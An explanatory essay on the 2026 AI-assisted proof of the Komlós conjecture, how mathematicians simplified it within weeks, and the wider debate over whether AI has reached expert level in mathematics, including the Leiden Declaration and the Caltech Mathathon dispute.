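János Komlós posed his conjecture in the early 1980s. It concerns problems like dividing players into two teams that are evenly matched on every skill. Each player has a score for each skill, and the squares of a player's scores add up to at most 1. Suppose three players have scores of (1, 0), (0.6, 0.8) and (0.8, 0.6) on two skills. If the first two play against the third, the team totals are (1.6, 0.8) and (0.8, 0.6), so the gaps are 0.8 and 0.2. Any other division leaves a gap of at least 1.2 on one of the skills.

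The conjecture is that there is a single number C such that, however many players and skills there are, some division keeps the gap on every skill at C or less.

A random division isn't good enough. For some groups of players, the gaps behave like draws from a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. The largest of a million such gaps is about 5, and this maximum keeps growing as you add skills. For this reason, D. Hajela conjectured in 1988 that no fixed C would work. Quanta Magazine (2026) reports that other mathematicians also suspected Komlós's conjecture was false, and that Komlós joked he had been "young and foolish" when he made it.

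Banaszczyk's 1998 bound on the gap for n players grows like √log n. *An Exposition of the Õ(log^(1/4) n) Bound for the Komlós Problem* (Bansal and Jiang, 2026) explains the first improvement on this rate, to roughly (log n)^(1/4). The number of players must rise from n to n⁴ to double the old bound, and from n to n¹⁶ to double the new one. But both bounds still grow without limit as n increases.

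Guo, Fang and Lu (September 2026) proved the conjecture with C = 3√(2π), about 7.52, in *Vector Balancing via Directional Total Variation*. They credit the discovery to the Odin Automatic AI Research Agent. Their statement on AI is one sentence long, so it doesn't show how much they guided the system.

The proof works backwards from a cube that contains every acceptable combination of gaps. For each player, it constructs a region where, from any point, you can reach the previous region by either adding or subtracting that player's scores. If none of the regions is empty, you can start with no players assigned and follow the regions back to the cube, which gives you the teams.

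Banaszczyk invented this way of constructing regions. The hard part is showing that the regions never shrink to nothing. In May 2026 G. Smirnov and Roman Vershynin had solved an easier version of the problem, in which you may leave out some of the players, by using smooth distributions that change little when shifted. Odin's proof shows that there is still a suitable distribution after every change of region, with the same limit on how fast it varies, so every player gets a team.

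The proof therefore mostly recombines existing ideas, with an important new step. It partly meets Gowers's standard, since it far surpassed the earlier bounds and set off a flurry of work, but its method resembled something experts had already tried.

### Thirty days of simplification

Most of the follow-up work appeared within a month. Hollom (2026) traces the sequence in *Proving the Komlós Conjecture Slowly* and then explains an elementary version of the proof.

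| Step | Who or what contributed it | Limit on the gap |
|---|---|---|
| First proof | Odin, prompted by Guo, Fang and Lu | 7.52 |
| Simplified proof | Afonso Bandeira | 28.3 |
| Elementary proof | Sankeerth Rao Karingula and Shachar Lovett, who refined it with GPT-6 Astra | 36 |
| Efficient algorithm | Odin, used by Guo, Fang and Lu | More than 8,000 |
| Better constants | Emrullah Akbas and Suvrit Sra, with AI help | 6.9013, or 37.54 with an efficient algorithm |
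| Exposition of the elementary proof | Lawrence Hollom, with AI help in understanding it | 31.2 |

*An elementary proof of the Komlós conjecture* (Karingula and Lovett, 2026) began as an attempt to understand Odin's argument. The paper's own proof needs only basic probability and calculus, and G. Dahia has since formally verified it in Lean.

The problem is like rearranging sand inside a cube that extends 36 units from its centre along every axis. The sand's balance point starts at the centre, and the aim is to move it to the point whose coordinates are the gaps between two teams. The balance point can't leave the cube, so no gap can be larger than 36.

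To assign a player with scores v, Karingula and Lovett must move the balance point by exactly v or −v. They make two half-weight copies of the sand and shift one by 3v and the other by −3v. At each point, they put the larger of the two amounts in a lower layer and the smaller in an upper layer. Sand in the upper layer can return to either of two places in the original pile. The original sand is spread so smoothly that at least a third of it ends up in the upper layer.

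When the sand returns, the lower layer can move the balance point by anything from −2v to 2v. The upper layer can then add anything from −v to v, depending on how much of it goes each way, so it can always bring the total to v or −v. For example, if the lower layer contributes 1.4v, the upper layer contributes −0.4v to make the total v. Returning the sand can ruin its smoothness, so the proof makes the copies for all the players before returning the sand.

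The two layers replace an extra coordinate that Odin's proof handles with much more advanced analysis. Hollom concludes that most of this analysis is unnecessary if you don't need the best constant, which the first proof didn't show. He also presents a simpler version that fails, to show why the proof needs the upper layer.

In *Tighter bounds on Komlós discrepancy*, Akbas and Sra (2026) returned to the more advanced approach and reduced C to 6.9013 by measuring more precisely how much a distribution overlaps with a shifted copy of itself. Hollom jokes that finding the true value will probably take "at least several more weeks". It is at least 1 + √2, or about 2.41.

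None of this gives a fast way to choose the teams, but Odin found one soon after the first proof. It guarantees a gap of at most 8,000, which means little for small problems, because no division of fewer than 8,000 players can produce a larger gap. Akbas and Sra's version lowers that limit to 37.54.

Bansal (2026) explains what was new in Odin's method in *On the Guo-Fang-Lu Algorithm for Komlós Discrepancy*. The method moves the players gradually towards one team or the other. A skill becomes dangerous if its gap nears the limit while many players are still undecided, and earlier methods could no longer limit the number of dangerous skills as the undecided players ran out. Odin's method combines all the skills into one matrix, giving more weight to the more dangerous ones, and keeps the matrix's largest eigenvalue at or below 1. This ensures at most one dangerous skill for every eight undecided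 players, so the algorithm can always find a move that is safe for all the dangerous skills. Bansal, who with Jiang made the first improvement on Banaszczyk's bound, calls this the "key new idea". His judgement is better evidence of originality than any of the automated ratings.

People also learned how far the result extends. A stronger conjecture was that the gaps could stay below a fixed limit after every player in a given order, not just at the end. Odin's first proof didn't settle this, but S. Kintali found a counterexample with AI assistance. The construction forces two gaps to be large at the same time, then rotates the coordinates by 45 degrees so that they combine into one gap √2 times as large. Repeating this makes the gap as large as you like.

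### Does a proof have to be understood?

Alpöge's 17-million-line proof of the Riemann hypothesis revived an old argument about what proofs are for. The argument has three premises:

1. Mathematicians value a proof largely for what it explains and what it lets them do next, and not only for establishing that a statement is true.
2. A proof gives people these benefits only if somebody can follow its reasoning.
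3. Nobody can follow some of the proofs that AI systems produce.

If all three are true, those proofs contribute less to mathematics than proofs people understand, though they still contribute something.

Tsafrir and colleagues trace the first premise to William Thurston, who in 1994 described mathematical progress as the growth of human understanding. The premise is most convincing when everyone already believes the statement being proved. For example, Goldbach's conjecture says that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. Gowers thinks he understands fairly well why it is true, because a simple probabilistic model of the primes predicts it. Learning only that it is true would therefore tell him little, but he lacks a technique strong enough to prove it. Experts had doubted the Komlós conjecture, however, so the answer alone was valuable too.

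The second premise is weaker than it looks, because mathematicians can use a theorem without understanding its proof. Suppose each student in a school belongs to at most 100 clubs, and you want to divide the students into two groups that split every club as evenly as possible. A classical theorem guarantees a division in which the two sides of each club differ by at most 199 students. The Komlós theorem lowers that limit to 75, and deriving the new limit from the theorem takes one line and uses nothing from its proof. Akbas and Sra also combined the theorem with other tools to prove new inequalities about matrices.

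Other advances did need the method. Hollom says one came from an internal OpenAI model, which applied the technique from Odin's proof to a related problem about keeping running totals small. The model's proof is also technical, and Hollom wonders whether someone could make it elementary. So one AI system can build on another's proof before most people understand either, and human understanding can fall further behind as mathematics advances.

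The third premise may be true only for a while, because explanations can come later. For Komlós they came within weeks, but conditions were unusually good because the problem was famous, the proof extended methods that specialists already knew, and several of them started work on it immediately. Bansal wrote his exposition for a reading group on the subject. Most of OpenAI's 722 papers from October won't get this much attention, and a proof that nobody reads doesn't give people the benefits described in the first premise.

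AI systems can also help explain results. Karingula and Lovett used GPT-6 Astra to simplify their proof and their writing, and Bansal used it to understand Odin's algorithm and to help with calculations. But Bansal and Hollom both say they wrote their expositions themselves, and Hollom did so only after fully understanding the material. AI helped experts understand Odin's work faster, but the Komlós episode doesn't show whether a model could have explained it equally well without the experts.

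## What mathematicians conclude about expert level

No test covers everything a research mathematician does, so the rest of the comparison depends on what mathematicians say. In 2026 their opinions went out of date within months. In July Kevin Buzzard told Roytburg that AI couldn't yet write a delicate 150-page proof, because language models fill gaps with plausible padding. By November Levent Alpöge and Claude had a correct proof of the Riemann hypothesis that ran to more than 250,000 pages in prose. Aaronson (2026), in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*, recalls being asked at dinner, the evening before the proof was announced, whether AI still needed several more years to prove the hypothesis. He warned against being sure of such things any more.

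An opinion therefore counts for more if it is recent, if the speaker has used the systems or checked their work, and if it goes against the speaker's own interest.

### How Litt, Gowers and Tao changed their minds

In March 2025, Daniel Litt of the University of Toronto bet Tamay Besiroglu that no AI system would write top-tier papers on its own by 2030. Besiroglu co-founded Mechanize, which builds training environments for AI. Litt put up $750 against Besiroglu's $250, so the bet made sense for him only if he thought his chance of losing was below one in four.

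Litt was the judge of the bet, and his two descriptions of its terms differ slightly. In a statement that Marginal Revolution's *Daniel Litt on AI and Math* (2026) reproduced in February, the standard is the best few papers of 2025, at a cost comparable to that of human experts. In an August interview, Be Giant's *Why this prof bet against AI’s math skills*, it is number theory papers as good as those in that year's *Annals of Mathematics*.

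In February he already expected to lose, and he conceded in early August, days after OpenAI announced its ten results. He told Be Giant that no system had yet met the standard but that one would very soon, so his concession was a forecast. OpenAI's October proof of the quasi-Riemann hypothesis may have met the standard since, but OpenAI didn't produce it with its usual single-prompt procedure, so it's unclear how far the model worked alone.

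Litt's reasons are more informative than the bet. He had assumed that a system able to write one *Annals* paper could write any of them, and he now says this is definitely wrong. He had also expected the models to need the same skills people use. He thinks they still lack many of these skills but can often manage without them because they are so far ahead of people in other ways, such as how much they know.

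In 2025, after AI systems reached gold-medal scores at the olympiad, Litt asked whether an AI proof of the Riemann hypothesis was clearly on the horizon and answered "Obviously not" (Willison's blog, 2025). But he added that some of the obstacles might soon disappear.

According to The Decoder's *AI keeps cracking unsolved math problems, and mathematicians have mixed feelings*, Timothy Gowers predicted in 2000 that computers would bring a golden age by taking over the boring parts of research. He expected the golden age to be short, because within a century computers would prove theorems well enough to transform pure mathematics. In the summer of 2026, he reported that GPT-5.6 Pro had twice solved, on the first attempt, a problem he had spent considerable time on.

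By 17 September, Gowers had no doubt that language models could prove interesting theorems. In *Why I didn’t sign the Fields medallists’ letter* (2026), he admits that this removes one of the main motivations for his research group in Cambridge, which tries to make computers prove theorems by studying how people do it. He had always known this might happen, but the speed surprised him.

Terence Tao predicted in 2023 that AI could be a reliable co-author by 2026, and The Decoder judges that he was right. In April 2026 he still described to Quanta Magazine "scattered successes among a big sea of unreported failures". On 11 September he signed a declaration that language models can solve major open problems in many fields. Later, after the quasi-Riemann result, he guessed that people and AI might together prove the full Riemann hypothesis by 2050, but the proof arrived within weeks.

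All three now rate the systems more highly than they did a year earlier. They were reacting to the same results, though, so their agreement is weaker evidence than three independent assessments would be.

### "AI already solves stated problems better than most experts"

Writing from MIT on 5 October, Etingof and Gerovitch (2026) say in *Mathematics of the Future* that language models can produce a decent result, and sometimes an excellent one, within an hour and with little or no human help. Their claim is easier to defend than the one the mathematician and broadcaster Kit Yates made on 27 November in *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026). Yates described the proof as the moment when people realised that AI had overtaken them at perhaps the hardest kind of thinking, but a number theorist had helped to find the proof.

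The strongest argument for this position is the range of fields the best systems covered in First Proof's tests. Most experts couldn't start on a stated problem picked at random from the whole of mathematics.

Outdoing specialists in the problem's own field is harder. Gowers's two experiences and the long list of problems that specialists had failed to solve suggest that models sometimes manage it. Abhishek Saha of Queen Mary University of London made a more modest comparison before GPT-6 Astra was available, saying that in his area the best models were at least as good as a solid and tireless PhD student. In one day with GPT-5.5 Pro, he did routine work that would previously have taken weeks.

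Some essays that seem to support the claim only assume it, so they aren't evidence for it. In his August essay, Tao asks readers to suppose that capable systems will arrive, then discusses what mathematicians should do. Litt (2026) explains in *The End of Mathematics* that a summit at OpenAI that month took "robustly superhuman" AI as its premise so that participants wouldn't spend time debating it.

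One objection is that the systems are strong only in certain areas of mathematics. Litt said in August that the systems' high-quality work covered "a fairly small sliver of what mathematicians do". Around the same time, the mathematician Trefor Bazett pointed out that AI did far better in fields such as graph theory than in others. The autumn's proofs in analysis and number theory have weakened this objection, but it still partly holds, because GPT-6 Astra failed on most of the hard Erdős conjectures.

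Silvia De Toffoli and Eamon Duede, who work on the philosophy of mathematics, object to the word "proof". In *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, they argue that a proof must be something people can share and learn from. Their objection doesn't affect the claim about solving stated problems, because the Riemann hypothesis is true whether or not anyone has learned why.

### "Solving is the smaller part of research"

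Litt and the First Proof organisers accept that AI solves hard problems but think that most of research consists of other work. Tamara Kolda, an applied mathematician who wrote one of First Proof's first ten questions, said that people bring her vague problems and that her main job is to turn them into precise mathematical questions. In *The Future of Math Research in the Age of AI* (February 2026), she wrote that an AI system might solve the resulting problem but had "no opinion on whether or not the question makes sense". Her human collaborators do have an opinion, and they sometimes change her whole approach.

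On 15 September Henry Cohn of MIT gave a more general reason in *The technical debt of AI-generated mathematics* (Cohn, 2026). He argues that people can't simply order the answers they need from a machine, because without understanding they don't know which answers they need. The UK's Academy for the Mathematical Sciences took a similar view in an October report. According to the release that Tao (2026) quotes in *The mathematical sciences in an AI-enabled world*, people will still be essential for finding promising questions and supplying key ideas.

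But there is little evidence about how well AI systems do these things, and it is mixed. In July Buzzard called machines "abysmal" at asking questions, saying that theirs were all boring, obviously true or obviously false. A month earlier, Anna Gilbert had published *First Proof, Second Proof*, her recollections of the workshop where mathematicians prepared problems for First Proof's second batch. She reports that a junior colleague there gave models several recent papers from his field and asked for follow-up questions. One was good enough that answering it would make a paper, and the colleague was "stunned, excited, and demoralized". This is a single anecdote, and Gilbert doesn't say how many bad questions came with the good one, but it contradicts the claim that the models can't ask good questions at all.

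A better-documented case involves AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system that writes programs and gradually improves them. In October 2025 five mathematicians used it to look for pairs of card shuffles that maximize a certain measure of complexity. AlphaEvolve ran overnight and produced about 50 lines of code. Jordan Ellenberg noticed that the program shrank to about five lines when the number of cards was a power of 2. The group studied these cases and discovered that the shuffles lying between such a pair form a high-dimensional cube. They had not been looking for cubes, and Geordie Williamson told Quanta Magazine that the structure had been in front of mathematicians for 50 years.

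AlphaEvolve produced the cubes, but people recognised them and saw why they mattered. The evidence on definitions is similar. Most of the AI solutions that Jenne and colleagues examined introduced no new definitions, and no AI system is known to have built a theory that mathematicians then adopted.

Some versions of this position would hold however much AI improved. In *What Remains Human in Mathematics in the Age of AI*, Moradifam (2026) argues that AI may suggest promising questions but that the mathematical community decides which are deep or interesting. This is true almost by definition, since a community's values are its own. It doesn't show that AI couldn't learn to predict those judgments and pose questions that mathematicians would admire.

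Litt (2026) writes in *A beginning for mathematics*, dated 13 September, that AI "arguably" does worse than people at building theories, asking questions and explaining results. But he thinks universities would be unwise to reorganise around those skills, because the models improve faster than universities change. He argues that even if a machine could also ask fundamental questions and write beautifully, mathematicians would still be needed, because the machine wouldn't by itself make people understand its answers.

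### "AI is a tool, and the results depend on the user"

Many regular users say that AI speeds up their work but still needs an expert in charge. One is Najib Idrissi of Université Paris Cité, who uses models to find references, suggest approaches and prove theorems. In *YAPOAI (Yet Another Post on AI)*, dated 3 October (Idrissi, 2026), he reports that they need "considerable supervision". When a model gives him a promising argument, he asks two or three others to look for flaws in it and then reads it critically himself. He doesn't treat their agreement as proof, because different models can make the same mistakes.

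Ravi Vakil's work with two colleagues shows what an expert can add. The three wanted to know how quickly certain spaces of curves start to resemble a simpler space as the degree of the curves increases. A system based on Google's Gemini proved an easy case so clearly that they saw how the general argument should go. They sketched it, and the system filled in the details. Vakil couldn't say whether the central idea came from the model or the people, but the system would have had no sketch to complete if they hadn't read its first proof and seen how to extend it.

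Many results don't fit this picture. Liam Price helped solve Erdős problems with proofs he couldn't check. First Proof's systems worked without human help, and OpenAI says most of its October results took one prompt. Experts can also use AI outside their own fields. Tao, Javier Gómez-Serrano and two DeepMind researchers tried AlphaEvolve on 67 problems from several areas. It slightly improved the best known answer on 23 and matched it on 36. Gómez-Serrano thought a specialist might have got any one of these results in a few months, but his team needed only a day or two for each.

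The user's skill therefore seems to matter less for proving a stated theorem than it did a year ago. It matters much more when the direction is uncertain, as when Alpöge recognised Stepanov's method in OpenAI's argument and steered Claude towards the Riemann hypothesis. It also matters when there is no Lean proof, because someone has to spot mistakes that look convincing.

### "The results are real, but the companies make them hard to interpret"

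Tao's *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (2026) reproduces in full the declaration he signed in September. The declaration's 25 signatories, all Fields medallists, don't deny what AI can do, but they object to companies using famous problems as benchmarks and to announcements so rushed that nobody has time to identify the new ideas or cite earlier work properly. They also fear that producing true-or-false answers ever faster "could destroy fertile ground instead of breathing life into new ideas".

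In August, Tao had given a reason for this fear, citing Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good one once people make it their target. Solved problems used to be a good sign of wider progress, but they may not be once companies aim only for solutions.

The faults that Tao listed in the public evidence, such as unreported failures and undisclosed costs, help make a strong case for skepticism about announcements like OpenAI's ten results in August. The Navier–Stokes dispute showed that even a fairly detailed account can leave doubts about whose ideas a proof used. But a company's conduct can't make a false theorem pass Lean's checks. Outsiders have also run their own tests, such as First Proof.

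Gowers agreed with much of the declaration but didn't sign it. He thinks mathematicians range from those who want to solve problems and value understanding as a means, to those who want understanding and solve problems to get it. He worried that the declaration treated the second attitude as the right one and might help to divide the profession. Litt disagrees on a more basic level, because he thinks the main issue is "the technology itself" and mathematicians therefore need a plan that works however the companies behave.

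### The Leiden Declaration

Mathematicians had tried to agree on rules before the September dispute. The *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics* (2026) came out of a workshop at the Lorentz Center in Leiden in September 2025. Its 16 authors, from 15 universities, include Ursula Martin of Oxford and Michael Harris of Columbia. Harris writes in his newsletter, Silicon Reckoner (2026), that they discussed its scope at length and that their relations to AI were "extremely varied". They published the declaration on 2 June 2026, and the International Mathematical Union endorsed it the same day.

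These mathematicians want their colleagues to disclose their use of AI tools, authors to keep their rights over their work, and people to remain responsible for mathematical results, but they don't reject AI. The University of Oxford (2026) lists the dangers that concern them, including unreliable results, missing citations, dependence on expensive commercial systems, loss of control over what mathematicians study, and hype that leads people to overestimate AI. Harris (2026), in *Protecting the Values of Mathematics as It Adapts to AI*, complains that company publicity, repeated uncritically by the press, distorts what mathematics is for.

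More than 3,000 people had signed the Leiden Declaration by July, but Gowers again wasn't among them. He had attended the workshop, and his *Thoughts about the Leiden Declaration* raises no great objection to the contents. He worried more that fewer people would spend years acquiring deep expertise, leaving a huge literature that no human community understands. The mathematician Kirwin Hampshire was harsher, calling the declaration "a well-muffled scream" that avoids the real loss. He finds creating new mathematics close to a spiritual experience, and the freedom to keep writing proofs for fun doesn't console him.

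The Leiden Declaration's warning about overestimating AI has held up worst. Some companies did exaggerate, but between June and November informed people more often underestimated AI than overestimated it. The declaration's demands about disclosure and credit have held up better, as the Navier–Stokes and Yang–Mills results showed. From September to November, the Fields Institute in Toronto ran online panels on how to put the recommendations into practice, according to the declaration's website.

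### The Caltech Mathathon

In August a few students at the California Institute of Technology planned a contest in which 100 teams would use AI to work on open problems for 40 hours. They asked Anthropic for $1 million in computing credits, expecting perhaps $50,000, and Anthropic agreed to the full amount. OpenAI promised to match it.

Tasmin Chu, a graduate student at Caltech, drafted an open letter asking them to suspend the event. The signatories feared a flood of poor papers and thought AI companies would take the credit for talented students' work. Tao and Sergei Gukov, a Caltech professor, then got the two sides talking, as Quanta Magazine reported on 22 October. During the talks, OpenAI withdrew, and Anthropic and the organisers agreed to end their partnership. A nonprofit led by Tao and the trading firm XTX Markets took over support for the event.

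In late September the organisers and critics jointly announced a new format. Mayla Ward, who had signed the letter, suggested that the teams look for new proofs of old results. Brian Zhao, one of the organisers, began collecting long, hard-to-follow proofs, including one that fills an entire 1963 journal issue. Teams would still have 40 hours with AI, but some would then spend two months revising and writing up their work with mentors. Both sides had accepted that mathematicians can advance the field without solving an open problem, and that AI can also help with this.

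Zhao said that 2,000 mathematicians had signed the letter and another 2,000 people had applied to take part or to judge. These numbers show how divided people were about the event, but neither they nor the Leiden signatures can replace a survey, because the people counted were self-selected and nobody asked them whether AI had reached expert level.

### Who benefits from which answer

AI company employees have an obvious interest in the first position. Alpöge works for Anthropic, so when he says Claude "far outpaced" him, he gives up personal credit but helps his employer. Ernest Ryu had moved to OpenAI by the time Quanta Magazine described how ChatGPT helped him settle his optimisation problem. Gilbert compares the situation to drug companies paying for medical research or even designing the trials, and says no AI company funds her.

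Some ties are weaker. Gowers discloses that OpenAI gives him free use of its best models and sometimes early access, but has never paid him. Litt spoke at OpenAI's summit at the invitation of one of its researchers. *Daniel Litt* (Li and Litt, 2026) is a podcast from the investment firm a16z. Although a16z invests in AI, Litt told its listeners that models still struggle with intuition, building theories and finding the right questions.

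Mathematicians outside the companies have their own interests. On 15 September, Antieau (2026), in *Fast math/slow math*, called the profession's fear "fundamentally economic". András Juhász of Oxford wrote on 24 October that he too feared for his job. In Proofs and Prompts' *AI and Mathematics* (2026), he complains that many of his colleagues confuse this fear with arguments about the purpose of research. Roytburg reports that US federal funding for mathematics had fallen by roughly 72% and that top universities were admitting 15% fewer PhD students, so mathematicians had reason to worry even before AI threatened their work.

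Despite this fear, Avigad (2026) reported in *The Future of Mathematics* on 5 October that his colleagues' responses were generally positive. However, he directs an institute for computer-aided reasoning, so he has a stake in the new methods.

The most credible statements are those that go against the speaker's interests. The Fields medallists had good reason to play down AI's ability, but they described it as able to solve major problems. Tristan Buckmaster, who accuses OpenAI of misconduct, nevertheless compared the Navier–Stokes result to the chess computer Deep Blue's victory over Garry Kasparov, as De Toffoli and Duede (2026) note in *After Math*. Fewer statements of this kind support the claim that asking questions and building theories will remain human work. Most of the people who make that claim would benefit if it were true, which is a good reason to test it.
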